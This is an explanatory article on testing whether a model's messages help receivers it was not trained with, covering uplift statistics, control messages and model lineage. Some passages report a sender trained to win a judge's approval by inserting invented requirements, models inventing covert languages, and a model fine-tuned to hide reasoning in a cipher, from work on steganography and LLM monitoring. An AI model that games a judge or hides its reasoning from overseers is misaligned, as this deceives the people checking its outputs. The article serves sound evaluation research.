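# Testing whether a model's outputs are useful by trying them on held-out and different-family receivers

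## What the test is for and when it is needed

Evaluators can judge a language model's writing by measuring how much it helps a reader, instead of asking a person or another model whether it looks good. One model writes an explanation, a piece of advice, a plan or a reasoning trace. A second model reads it and attempts a task, and the writer's score is how much the second model improves. Developers can also use that score as a reward, so that the writer learns by trial and error to produce text that helps. To check this procedure, an evaluator tests the trained writer's output on held-out receivers, which are models that had no part in the training, especially models of a different origin.

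The model whose output gets the score is the *sender*. The *receiver* is a model that gets the sender's output and then attempts a task, and the *message* is that output as the receiver sees it. *Uplift* is the receiver's score with the message minus its score without it, on the same tasks:

uplift = score with message − score without message

In a typical case, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *How to Train Your Advisor*) trained a small open-weight Qwen model to advise GPT-4.1 mini on tax returns. GPT-4.1 mini is the larger model, and they could not change its weights. Each problem consists of a person's tax profile and the full filing instructions, and the answer is the amount owed or refunded. GPT-4.1 mini makes a first attempt, the advisor reads it and writes advice, and GPT-4.1 mini revises. The advisor's reward is 1 if the final figure is right and 0 otherwise. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8%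 of the test problems right on its own. It got 52.0% with advice from the untrained advisor, an uplift of −12.8 points. With advice from the trained advisor it got 76.8%, an uplift of +12.0 points.

GPT-4.1 mini is the *training receiver* in this example, because the developers trained the sender on its uplift. A *held-out receiver* is one that the developers used neither to train the sender nor to choose among its versions. Asawa and colleagues tried the same advisor on GPT-5.2, whose score rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. This is good evidence that the advice does not depend on the quirks of GPT-4.1 mini, though the test set held only 25 problems. A *model family* is a group of models that share an origin, through common weights, training data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), whatever their brand names. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 mini belong to the same family, so the result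 is weaker evidence that the advice would help models from other makers. Asawa and colleagues also report that advisors trained with a GPT model can help Claude.

The test is needed whenever someone has optimized a sender on one receiver and wants to claim more than a good score on that receiver. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a training run with 200 examples, 20 passes and 8 samples per example takes 32,000 calls to the receiver, which would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. Developers therefore often train with a cheap receiver and deploy with an expensive one, so the training score comes from a different model than the one in use. The test is also needed if the sender will serve many receivers, or if the receiver stands in for human readers. The same problem can occur without reinforcement learning, because a tool that generates many prompts and keeps the highest scorer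 also fits its output to the receiver that did the scoring.

There is little reason to run the test if the training receiver is the only model that will ever read the messages and its score is all that matters, because the messages then only need to suit that model.

The practice is growing. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a critic that learns from the final results of a frozen agent. The agent requests advice when it is uncertain. *AdviSD* (2026) goes further towards fitting one reader by studying which corrections are useful for a particular pair of advisor and executor.

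### Why a high score is ambiguous

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a receiver model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The writer sees ten of the receiver's attempts at a set of puzzles, marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for all further puzzles. After training, the writer's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 5.5 before training. This result doesn't show whether the writer learned to write prompts that help models in general or only gpt-oss-20b.

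Singhal and colleagues then ran the trained writer with five other receivers. They gave it fresh attempts from each receiver, so it could adapt to them.

| Receiver | Mean uplift in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (training receiver) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

Most of the gain carried over to the larger model of the same family, but almost none carried over to the other models. Singhal and colleagues note that the best of ten prompts still gave gpt-5-nano a gain of 8.5 points. But they picked that prompt by its score on the test set, which inflates the result, so the mean over all ten better estimates what a user would get.

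Five things can produce a high score on the training receiver.

- *Real usefulness.* The message contains something true and relevant that the receiver lacked. Any competent reader who lacked it would do better with it.
- *Tailoring.* The sender has honestly adapted the message to one receiver's habits, tools or gaps in knowledge. Asawa and colleagues give this as the reason why some of their advisors did slightly less well with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o mini, their training receiver.
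- *A private code.* The message contains content that helps only receivers able to decode it. They may have that ability from training with the sender or from a shared origin.
- *Answer leakage.* The message helps by stating or giving away the answer when it was meant to explain or guide. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study in which one model solves a problem with another's reasoning trace, counts extraction of the answer among several distinct ways in which such a trace can help.
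- *A shared weakness.* Current models have a flaw in common, and the same content raises scores on all of them without real merit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained to win one judge's approval learned to insert invented requirements into its answers, and GPT-4.1, also acting as judge, tended to take them for the user's own.

### What a change of receiver removes

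The test changes the receiver while keeping the sender and the tasks fixed. Only uplift that does not depend on the original receiver should remain. How much remains also depends on how closely related the two receivers are.

| Source of the uplift | New receiver of the same family | New receiver of another family |
|---|---|---|
| Real usefulness | remains | remains |
| Tailoring | may partly remain | mostly disappears |
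| Private code | may remain | disappears or turns negative |
| Answer leakage | remains | remains |
| Shared weakness | remains | remains |

A fall in uplift when the receiver is replaced therefore points to tailoring or a private code. Stable uplift is evidence against both, but not against answer leakage or a shared weakness, which need separate tests. An answer written into the message helps any receiver that can read it, and a flaw common to all current models is present in every replacement.

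The test needs a receiver from a different family because a relative of the training receiver can decode a message that other receivers can't. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to invent a covert language. Pairs with similar architectures communicated more successfully than mixed pairs, even when each model had developed its language separately.

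A useful message can also help a new receiver less because that receiver already has the information in it. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to help GPT-4o mini translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. The advice raised the translation score from 33.1 to 45.8. With GPT-5, the same advisor raised the score only from 46.2 to 47.8, but GPT-5 had started close to a human expert's 51.6 and had less room to improve. A small uplift on a strong receiver is weak evidence of gaming until someone has checked how much that receiver could have improved.

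### The effect in its simplest form

The clearest demonstrations come from research on emergent communication, in which small neural networks must invent a language to solve a joint task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, studied the subject for its bearing on theories of consciousness, but one of their control experiments changes the receiver.

Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from scratch, each pair with a different random seed. Each agent has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The correct action is the sum, modulo 3, of the relevant state, a context number that the acting agent can see, and the step number. Agents can learn their partner's state only through messages, and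 at each step an agent either sends one of six symbols or stays silent. Both agents share a reward that depends on correct actions and doesn't specify which symbol stands for which state.

The experiment compared accuracy with messages to accuracy when every incoming message was replaced with silence. Between agents that had trained together, messages raised mean accuracy over the two actions by 0.288, from about 0.65 to 0.94. The mean understates the effect because accuracy on the action that concerns an agent's own state was 0.975 with or without messages. On the action that concerns the partner's state, messages raised accuracy from 0.333, which is chance, to 0.911.

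Then Wu and Xiao combined senders from one training run with receivers from another. Across 90 such pairings the mean gain was 0.001, and in 51 of them the messages did harm. The receiver interprets the sender's symbols using the code from its own training run, so it acts on a state that the sender does not have. A few pairings did better because their codes happened to agree.

The gains of 0.288 and 0.001 may not be on the same scale and should not be subtracted from each other, because Wu and Xiao give the 0.001 directly after a different measure, the receiver's probability of the correct state at the first step. On the same scale as the 0.288, pairing first agents with first agents and second agents with second agents, instead of with their trained partners, gave mean gains of 0.037 and 0.044, with wide variation. The 90 pairings also reuse the same ten runs, so they are far from 90 independent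 trials, and Wu and Xiao report no significance test on them for that reason. Neither limitation changes the main finding that all ten runs produced messages that carried real information and earned a high score, but almost none of the benefit remained when the partner changed.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, found the same collapse in a simulated search task. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle, which must drive there. Over 25 training runs, success was 0.980 with the training partner and 0.144 across the 600 ordered pairings of different runs. A hand-written controller that gets no messages reaches 0.242, so messages from another run's observer were worse than none. Chauhan and Bera also looked for the best translation between the codes, but at least 77% of the gap remained, so the codes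 evidently differed in more than their labels.

Language models differ from these agents in two ways that should weaken the effect, though neither is guaranteed to prevent it. The receiver is usually frozen, so it cannot learn a new code along with the sender, and the sender starts from human language, which other models also read. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught their agents color words from human data and then trained them further in a game of picking out a color. With a single listener, the pair still communicated well, but words such as "green" came to cover scattered patches of color space that no human category resembles, which shows that a private code can consist of ordinary words. With 5 or 30 listeners, the categories became more compact.

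### Origin in research on unfamiliar partners

The idea of testing with strangers is older than trained advisors and comes from work on agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. In one early form, ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010, a robot joins an existing team, for instance to play soccer, and has to work out during play what its teammates do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a stricter version in which the agents have no time to adapt.

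Their smallest example is a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot talk each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and always score 1 point, but a stranger from another training run has probably settled on a different one. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to such choices by randomly relabeling interchangeable parts of the game for each player, so that arbitrary conventions no longer help them score.

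Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Their standard agents scored 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs, which they call cross-play. One agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and another read the same hint as "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, but the score with the training partner was almost unchanged at 23.93, so that score alone would not have revealed the improvement.

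Cross-play between independent runs is still the usual evaluation in this field, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Its limits were clear early on. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents, one trained conventionally and one trained with Other-Play. The conventional agent had scored 20.99, an apparently good result, in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, against 15.75 for the Other-Play agent. The conventional agent had not trained with its cross-play partners, but they were too similar to it for the test to show how it would do with anyone else.

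## Measuring how much a message helps one receiver

A transfer test compares uplift on one receiver with uplift on another, so an error in either measurement distorts the comparison. Measuring uplift on a single receiver takes four steps:

1. Choose tasks that the receiver sometimes fails without help and that have a reliable grader.
2. Run the receiver on each task with the message and without it, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
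3. For each task, subtract the score without the message from the score with it.
4. Average the differences over all tasks.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. In *AdviSD*, where a small model advises a larger agent, the advice goes at the end of a temporary copy of the latest user message, under a fixed header. If the advisor abstains, the agent gets the same prompt without the header or the advice. The two conditions also need the same tools, decoding settings and number of attempts. If the receiver revises a first answer after reading advice, it should also get to revise without advice, because a second attempt can help by itself. If the agent can open files, those files must not contain the answers. *SkillCenter* (2026), a study of a large library of instructions for agents, removed the reference answers while the agent worked and restored them only for grading.

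The receiver should be tested with and without the message at the same time, because providers sometimes change the model behind an API. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) study how a public registry can decide which skills to list. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for it. They run the agent with and without the skill on each task, in random order and in identical environments. In their simulations, every decision rule failed when the stored baseline was outdated, and useless skills passed 65% to 99% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

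Choosing tasks that the receiver sometimes fails can also make a useless message appear to help. Suppose a receiver has a 50% chance of solving each task. An evaluator runs it once, keeps the tasks it failed, and uses that run as the baseline. The baseline is then 0%, and a second run with a blank message scores about 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator can select tasks with screening runs, discard those results, and run a new baseline on the selected tasks.

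### The paired standard error

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 tasks once in each condition. The message turns 30 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, and the other 160 results stay the same. The difference d is therefore +1 on 30 tasks, −1 on 10 tasks and 0 on 160.

uplift = (30 − 10) / 200 = 0.10, or 10 points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired results like these:

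standard error = √( variance of d / n ), where variance of d = sum of (d − mean d)² / (n − 1)

The sum of the squared differences is 40. Subtracting n times the squared mean, 200 × 0.01 = 2, leaves 38.

variance of d = 38 / 199 = 0.191

standard error = √(0.191 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 3.1, or about 4 to 16 points

Pairing makes this interval narrower because it compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel. If the receiver solved 100 tasks without the message and 120 with it, treating the two results as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from 0.3 to 19.7. When only a few tasks change, an exact McNemar test is safer than the interval. It uses only the tasks that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. For a split of 30 to 10, the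 probability is about 0.2%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. For a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the shared passages. Tasks from one template or one codebase need the same correction. Repeated runs of a task are not independent either, so the evaluator should average them and count the task once.

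Repeated runs are still worth doing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of tasks, and averaging over runs reduces only the first. On a coding test with 164 tasks, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects even larger reductions when the two systems are similar, as they are when one receiver runs with and without a message. Setting the sampling temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller warns, it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between tasks.

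The evaluator should fix the number of tasks in advance, unless they use a test designed for early stopping. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated an evaluator who repeats an ordinary t-test after every new task and stops at the first significant result. Useless skills passed 20% to 35% of the time. They calculate that a single test needs 137 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 10 points.

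A simple check of the whole setup is to run the receiver twice without a message and treat one run as if it had included a message. The uplift should be zero within its error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Usable information

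The theory behind uplift comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's information theory, these messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For a reader who can't decrypt them, they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors, which represents what a class of readers is able to do. With M for the message and Y for the correct answer, the usable information is

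Iᵥ(M → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | M)

Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average surprise, −log p(Y), that any predictor in the family V can achieve without the message, and Hᵥ(Y | M) is the lowest with it. The difference measures how much the message improves the best prediction that a predictor in V can make. If V contains every possible function, the difference equals Shannon's mutual information.

Under this definition, processing a text can increase its usable information. Decryption, for example, adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the content available to more readers. Similarly, a worked explanation can help a receiver even if everything in it follows from the task.

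Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, adapted the measure to single examples:

PVI(m → y) = log₂ g′[m](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′[m](y) is the probability that the best predictor with the message gives to the correct answer, and g[∅](y) is the probability that the best predictor with an empty input gives to it. A message that raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 is worth 1 bit on that example, and one that lowers it from 1/4 to 1/8 is worth −1 bit. The average over all examples can't be negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore the message. This doesn't hold for a frozen language model, so bad messages can lower its average score.

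A receiver usually sees the task as well as the message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure what the message adds to the task, and they allow any score in place of the logarithm. With T for the task and U for the best average score that the family can reach, their formula is

Iᵥ(M → Y | T) = Uᵥ(Y | T, M) − Uᵥ(Y | T)

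If the score is accuracy, this is uplift, except that the formula refers to the best that a class of receivers could do, while an experiment measures what one receiver does with one prompt. Anwar and colleagues note that prompting may underestimate what a model can do, so a low uplift sometimes means that the receiver needed a clearer instruction to use the message.

Because the measure depends on V, a message has uplift only relative to a receiver. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skills for web development on four models. They paired the skills with suitable projects and measured the uplift of each of the 117 pairs on every model. The uplifts for any two models were nearly uncorrelated (−0.08 to +0.12). On one project, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 33 points and lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen models by 22 points each.

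### Accuracy and log-probabilities

Computing usable information in its original form requires the receiver's log-probabilities. Within one receiver, these can be more sensitive than accuracy because they reflect small shifts toward the right answer even when the receiver's answer stays the same. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, using the probability of the correct answer instead of one sampled answer reduces the variance by two thirds. This works only when the receiver answers immediately, without reasoning in text first.

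Log-probabilities are a poor scale for comparing receivers because they mix correctness with confidence. Suppose two receivers answer questions with two options. The message raises the first receiver's probability for the right answer from 0.60 to 0.99, a gain of 0.72 bits, though it already favored that answer. It raises the second receiver's probability from 0.40 to 0.60, which is a gain of only 0.58 bits but changes its answer from wrong to right. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when they trained models for too long, usable information fell to its lowest level while accuracy declined only slightly, because the models had become less certain of answers they still got right.

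Anwar and colleagues avoid log-probabilities for similar reasons. They describe comparing log-probabilities between models as brittle and sensitive to differences in style. Some providers also don't reveal them. Accuracy, the share of tasks a receiver solved, means the same thing for every receiver. It is less sensitive than log-probabilities, but repeated runs can partly make up for that.

### Tasks that distort uplift

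Reports of uplift should include the receiver's baseline, because a receiver that already does well has little room to gain, as with GPT-5 on the Kalamang translations. Anwar and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from reasoning traces than the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote them, because it started from a lower baseline. Some tasks, however, are so hard that no message of the intended kind could make the receiver succeed.

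The measured benefit of a message also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. On tasks that a receiver nearly always solves, a message can lower the score much more than it can raise it. Yang and Fan found that skills lowered all four models' scores by 4.0 to 10.7 points on easy tasks but caused no consistent loss on harder ones. Each model gets two attempts, and they attribute the losses to skills that prescribe details such as button text, which make the second attempt repeat the first one's mistake. The same skills would have looked worse on a test set with more easy tasks.

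Some tasks accept any reply. *SKILL.PNG* (Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues, 2026) trained images to work as skills for models that read both pictures and text. One of its benchmarks covers travel planning, and the grader checks whether the model's code leaves the stored data in the right state. In 345 of the 1,400 test turns, the correct solution changes nothing, so every reply passes. Without a skill, Gemma-4-E4B-it scored 24.7%, which includes only one success on the other 1,055 turns. An image raised its score by 37.8 points over all turns, or about 50 points on those 1,055. Tasks that every reply passes can't show whether a message helps or harms the receiver. An evaluator can find them by submitting an empty or irrelevant reply to the grader and removing every task that it passes.

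If other tasks have to be dropped, for instance because the software crashed, the rule for dropping them must not depend on whether the message was present. Otherwise, if a message causes crashes, the resulting failures would be left out of the count.

### Control messages

Uplift shows that a message helped, but not what it helped with. To find out, the evaluator runs the same tasks with other messages and subtracts their scores from the real message's score.

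| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| No message | The receiver would have succeeded anyway |
| A message written for another task | Any message from this sender would help |
| Filler of equal length | A longer prompt is enough |
| The untrained sender's message | Training added nothing |
| The bare answer | The message helps only by giving the answer |

Testing the receiver with no message shows whether the message helps. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) gave a small Qwen model competition mathematics problems and four candidate solutions to each. When all four were wrong, the model still solved 15.5% of the problems, which suggests that it combined useful steps from failed attempts. But it solved 27.7% of the same problems without the candidates, so on balance they did harm.

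A message written for another task can serve as a control, but it can mislead the receiver. Farmanfarmaian also showed the model solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length, and its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than with no solutions at all. More than half of its wrong answers repeated an answer from the unrelated solutions. A real message may therefore beat this control without being useful, so the comparison still needs a no-message condition. The substitute should also resemble the real message. *AdviSD* uses advice from other tasks to calibrate its training, and its procedure for choosing that advice would work here. It prefers advice from the same category of task, then from a similar stage of the interaction, then of similar length. If the sender's advice is meant to be general, a message from a related task may legitimately help, and the difference between the real message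 and the substitute measures only the value of the task-specific part.

Yang and Fan replaced each skill with an irrelevant one whose length was within 5% of the original's. This let them split the uplift, in points, into an effect of length and an effect of content.

| Receiver | Uplift | Due to length | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
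| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The first two models lost accuracy mainly because the prompt was longer, so a shorter skill might help them. Length made little difference for the other two. The skill's content seems to have lowered their accuracy, so they need a better skill. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), neither length nor content had a measurable effect. Agents passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 66.9% with guidance about office supplies and 67.5% with real data-science skills.

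Filler can itself change a receiver's accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Fibonacci numbers placed in the prompt slightly improved a Qwen model's multiplication, while lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy almost to zero. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler helped only when it stood between the question and the answer. Seeth and colleagues' control, an image of random noise, changed scores by −6.7 to +3.0 points. The filler should therefore occupy the same place as the message, and two or more kinds of filler are better than one. A placebo that gives advice about how to work may even be useful. Chettupalli and Dingari's procedure admitted one because it raised the pass rate.

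Uplift over no advice can differ from the gain due to training, because the untrained sender's message may already help or harm the receiver. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the receiver, *AdviSD* reports 57.8% on a test of tool use without advice, 56.1% with advice from the untrained advisor and 67.8% with advice from the trained one. Uplift is 10.0 points, but training improved the advice by 11.7 points because the untrained advisor did slight harm. In contrast, the prompt writer that Singhal and colleagues trained had about a third of its final uplift before training.

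Farmanfarmaian compared showing the receiver full candidate solutions with showing only their final answers, in cases where at least two of the four candidates were correct. Full solutions led by 16.1 points when the grader took the first answer in each response, but by only 0.8 points when it took the last, so the reasoning added almost nothing beyond the final answers. The first-answer rule can misjudge a response that quotes a candidate's answer before giving its own. The comparison can also change with whether the receiver must answer immediately or may reason first, so that requirement must be the same in both conditions.

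## Choosing receivers that are truly of a different origin

To find out whether uplift depends on one receiver, an evaluator has to compare the training receiver with others that have as little in common with it as possible. These should also be unrelated to the sender, because a private code can come from a shared origin. In the tax example, the advisor was a Qwen model and the training receiver was GPT-4.1 mini, so another Qwen model would be a poor choice of outside receiver, even though it had no part in the training.

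### What makes two models related

Two models can be related in four ways, and many pairs are related in several of them at once.

- *Starting weights.* Developers often take a finished model and train it further, a step called fine-tuning. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B both started as Mistral 7B.
- *Pretraining data.* Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Different organizations made the OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, but some of these models learned from versions of the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl.
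- *A common teacher.* Two models that learned from a third model's outputs may have picked up the same habits from it.
- *A shared tokenizer.* A tokenizer splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model processes. Llama 3.1 reads up to three digits as one token, while Qwen2.5 reads every digit separately. A message that depends on such splits may not work on a model that splits text differently.

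Brand names are a poor guide to these relationships. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own model, R1. The pretrained weights come from Llama and the style of reasoning comes from R1, so the model is related to both and can't serve as a receiver of a different origin for a sender trained with either. DeepSeek also made versions from Qwen models.

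A model can also be mislabeled. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, point out that a company reselling access to a model may substitute a cheaper one. Research documentation can contain mistakes too. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed small models with different random starting weights. They found that a public set released for this purpose did not have them, so they had to train their own.

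An evaluator should record each receiver's starting model, pretraining data, teacher and tokenizer, where these have been published. Makers of closed models reveal little of this, so it is safest to count all of one maker's closed models as one family.

### Inferring lineage from behavior

Where records are missing, an evaluator can estimate lineage from what the models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics, in which researchers compare how often two populations carry each variant of a gene. In their version, an unfinished piece of text takes the place of the gene, and a model's continuations take the place of the variants. It has four steps:

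1. Cut off lines of mathematics or code partway to get 128 unfinished texts.
2. Have each model continue every text 32 times.
3. Keep only the first four characters of each continuation, so that models with different tokenizers remain comparable.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of models is.

similarity = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

distance = −log(similarity)

P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of text g that begin with the characters a, and P₂(a|g) is the same share for the second model. The sums run over all texts and all continuations. Suppose there is only one text, which model A continues with "blue" 80% of the time and "dark" 20%. Model B gives "blue" 60% and "dark" 40%, so its similarity to A is 0.94 and its distance from A is 0.06. Model C gives "blue" 10% and "grey" 90%, so its similarity to A is 0.11 and its distance is 2.2.

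An algorithm then turns the distances into a family tree. For five models from the Mistral family with a published ancestry, the tree matched the true one. When Yax and colleagues used code instead of mathematics, the branches were still right but the root was in the wrong place. They also compared 111 open and 45 closed models, and most grouped with their own families. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were harder to tell apart, probably because they share web data. The method is less reliable for models available only through a chat interface, because the interface adds text to the prompt.

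Liu and colleagues developed a method that identifies a model from its ordinary responses to varied requests. A second language model reads each response, and a simple classifier uses the second model's internal states to predict which model wrote it. In a test on 100 models, the classifier was right 50.4% of the time from one response and 96.2% of the time from 100 responses, and the remaining errors were all between models of the same family. The classifier can only identify models it was trained on, and its accuracy fell to 33.0% when the responses concerned mathematics instead of the software tasks it had learned from.

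For choosing receivers, knowing whether two given models are related is more useful. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier for this on 116 pairs, half of which were a model and its descendant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder version of the test, they held out whole families while fitting the classifier.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar families | Accuracy on held-out families |
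|---|---|---|
| READER, with a Llama model reading | 78.1% | 66.3% |
| READER, with a Qwen model reading | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| PhyloLM | 75.8% | 70.6% |

An evaluator considering a new model family should expect results like those in the last column. On familiar families, 94% of the pairs that PhyloLM classified as related really were, but it found only 55% of the related pairs. The corresponding figures for READER with a Llama model were 93% and 62%. A match is therefore good evidence that two models are related, but the evaluator wants to establish that they are independent, and the lack of a match is weak evidence of that.

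These methods are better at ranking pairs than at classifying them. On held-out families, PhyloLM scored a related pair above an unrelated one about 90% of the time. Evaluators can therefore rank candidate receivers by distance and drop any that are suspiciously close to the training receiver. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was consistently among the nearest neighbors of QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, as expected from its Qwen base. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were also close neighbors. Liu and colleagues treat this only as similar behavior, because nobody has established a common lineage, but a cautious evaluator would still not use either model as an independent receiver for the other.

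### Evidence that relatives share codes

In the experiments on covert language in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, a sender described one of ten images and a receiver had to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The sender first invented a covert language for the images. The receiver saw the same images and invented its own language, without access to the sender's. The pairs with "similar architectures" in this study had the same model in both roles. These are the results for everyday photographs:

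| Sender | Accuracy with the same model as receiver | Accuracy with the best other receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 15% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 42% | 17% |
| Pixtral-12B | 71% | 14% |

Differences in ability don't explain this pattern. GPT-4o was the best at the ordinary-language version of the game and Pixtral was the worst, but Pixtral understood its own covert descriptions far better than GPT-4o did. Other models could also use the codes once they had the dictionary. When Pixtral shared its dictionary, Qwen's accuracy rose from 14% to 81%. The gaps were smaller for other images. On Qwen's descriptions of flags, for example, Qwen scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 48%.

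The receivers in these games knew that there was a code, whereas a receiver in a transfer test normally doesn't. The study also tested models that read the covert descriptions as ordinary language. GPT-4o did best in eight of nine comparisons, mostly regardless of which model had sent the description, so a receiver's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was related to the sender. The experiment shows that copies of a model can develop compatible codes, but not that a copy will decode them if it doesn't know there is a code.

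Anwar and colleagues found a similar advantage for related models in text. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then had other models try to recover a secret from that reasoning. Readers based on GPT-4.1 came closer to the fine-tuned model's own performance than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 readers could partly decode the cipher because they had inherited similar tendencies. They also mention that more advanced models may have stricter guardrails, so the GPT-5 readers may have refused a task they could do. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving each reader the same reasoning in plain text, since a reader that still withholds the secret is doing so for some reason other than the cipher.

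A receiver closely related to the sender may still be unable to decode its messages. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips using four code words. A second version, trained with two of the four words, got 71% of the first version's uplift from the encoded reasoning. A version trained without code words got 8%.

### Subliminal learning

A related effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A "student" model trains on data written by a "teacher" model and picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the data have no visible connection to that trait. In the standard experiment, the teacher prefers a certain animal and writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any reference to the animal, but the student still comes to prefer it. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the teacher and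 student started from the same model. In their theory, a training step that brings such a student closer to the teacher's outputs also tends to bring it closer to the teacher in other respects.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on a model's internal activations. A trait corresponds to a direction in these activations, and researchers can strengthen the trait by pushing the activations in that direction. The push also makes the model better at predicting text it wrote under the trait's influence, so training on that text tends to produce the same push. The improvement in prediction is less reliable for text from another model, because part of the direction is specific to each model.

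Skills can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 model learned to count letters and then wrote training text for other models. Students that started from the same Qwen model gained 16.8 points in letter counting in one setup and 32.5 in another. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Direct training is a useful control for transfer tests as well, because it shows that the different-family receiver could learn the task but failed to get the information.

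The effect sometimes crosses between families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote one million number sequences. Qwen students trained on these sequences named cats as their favorite in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller runs showed the same difference.

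Tang and colleagues studied which parts of a shared origin matter. They trained many students on numbers from teachers whose relationship to the students was known, and compared these students with controls whose teachers had no preference. Most of the students were small Pythia models.

| Relationship of teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those, in points |
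|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
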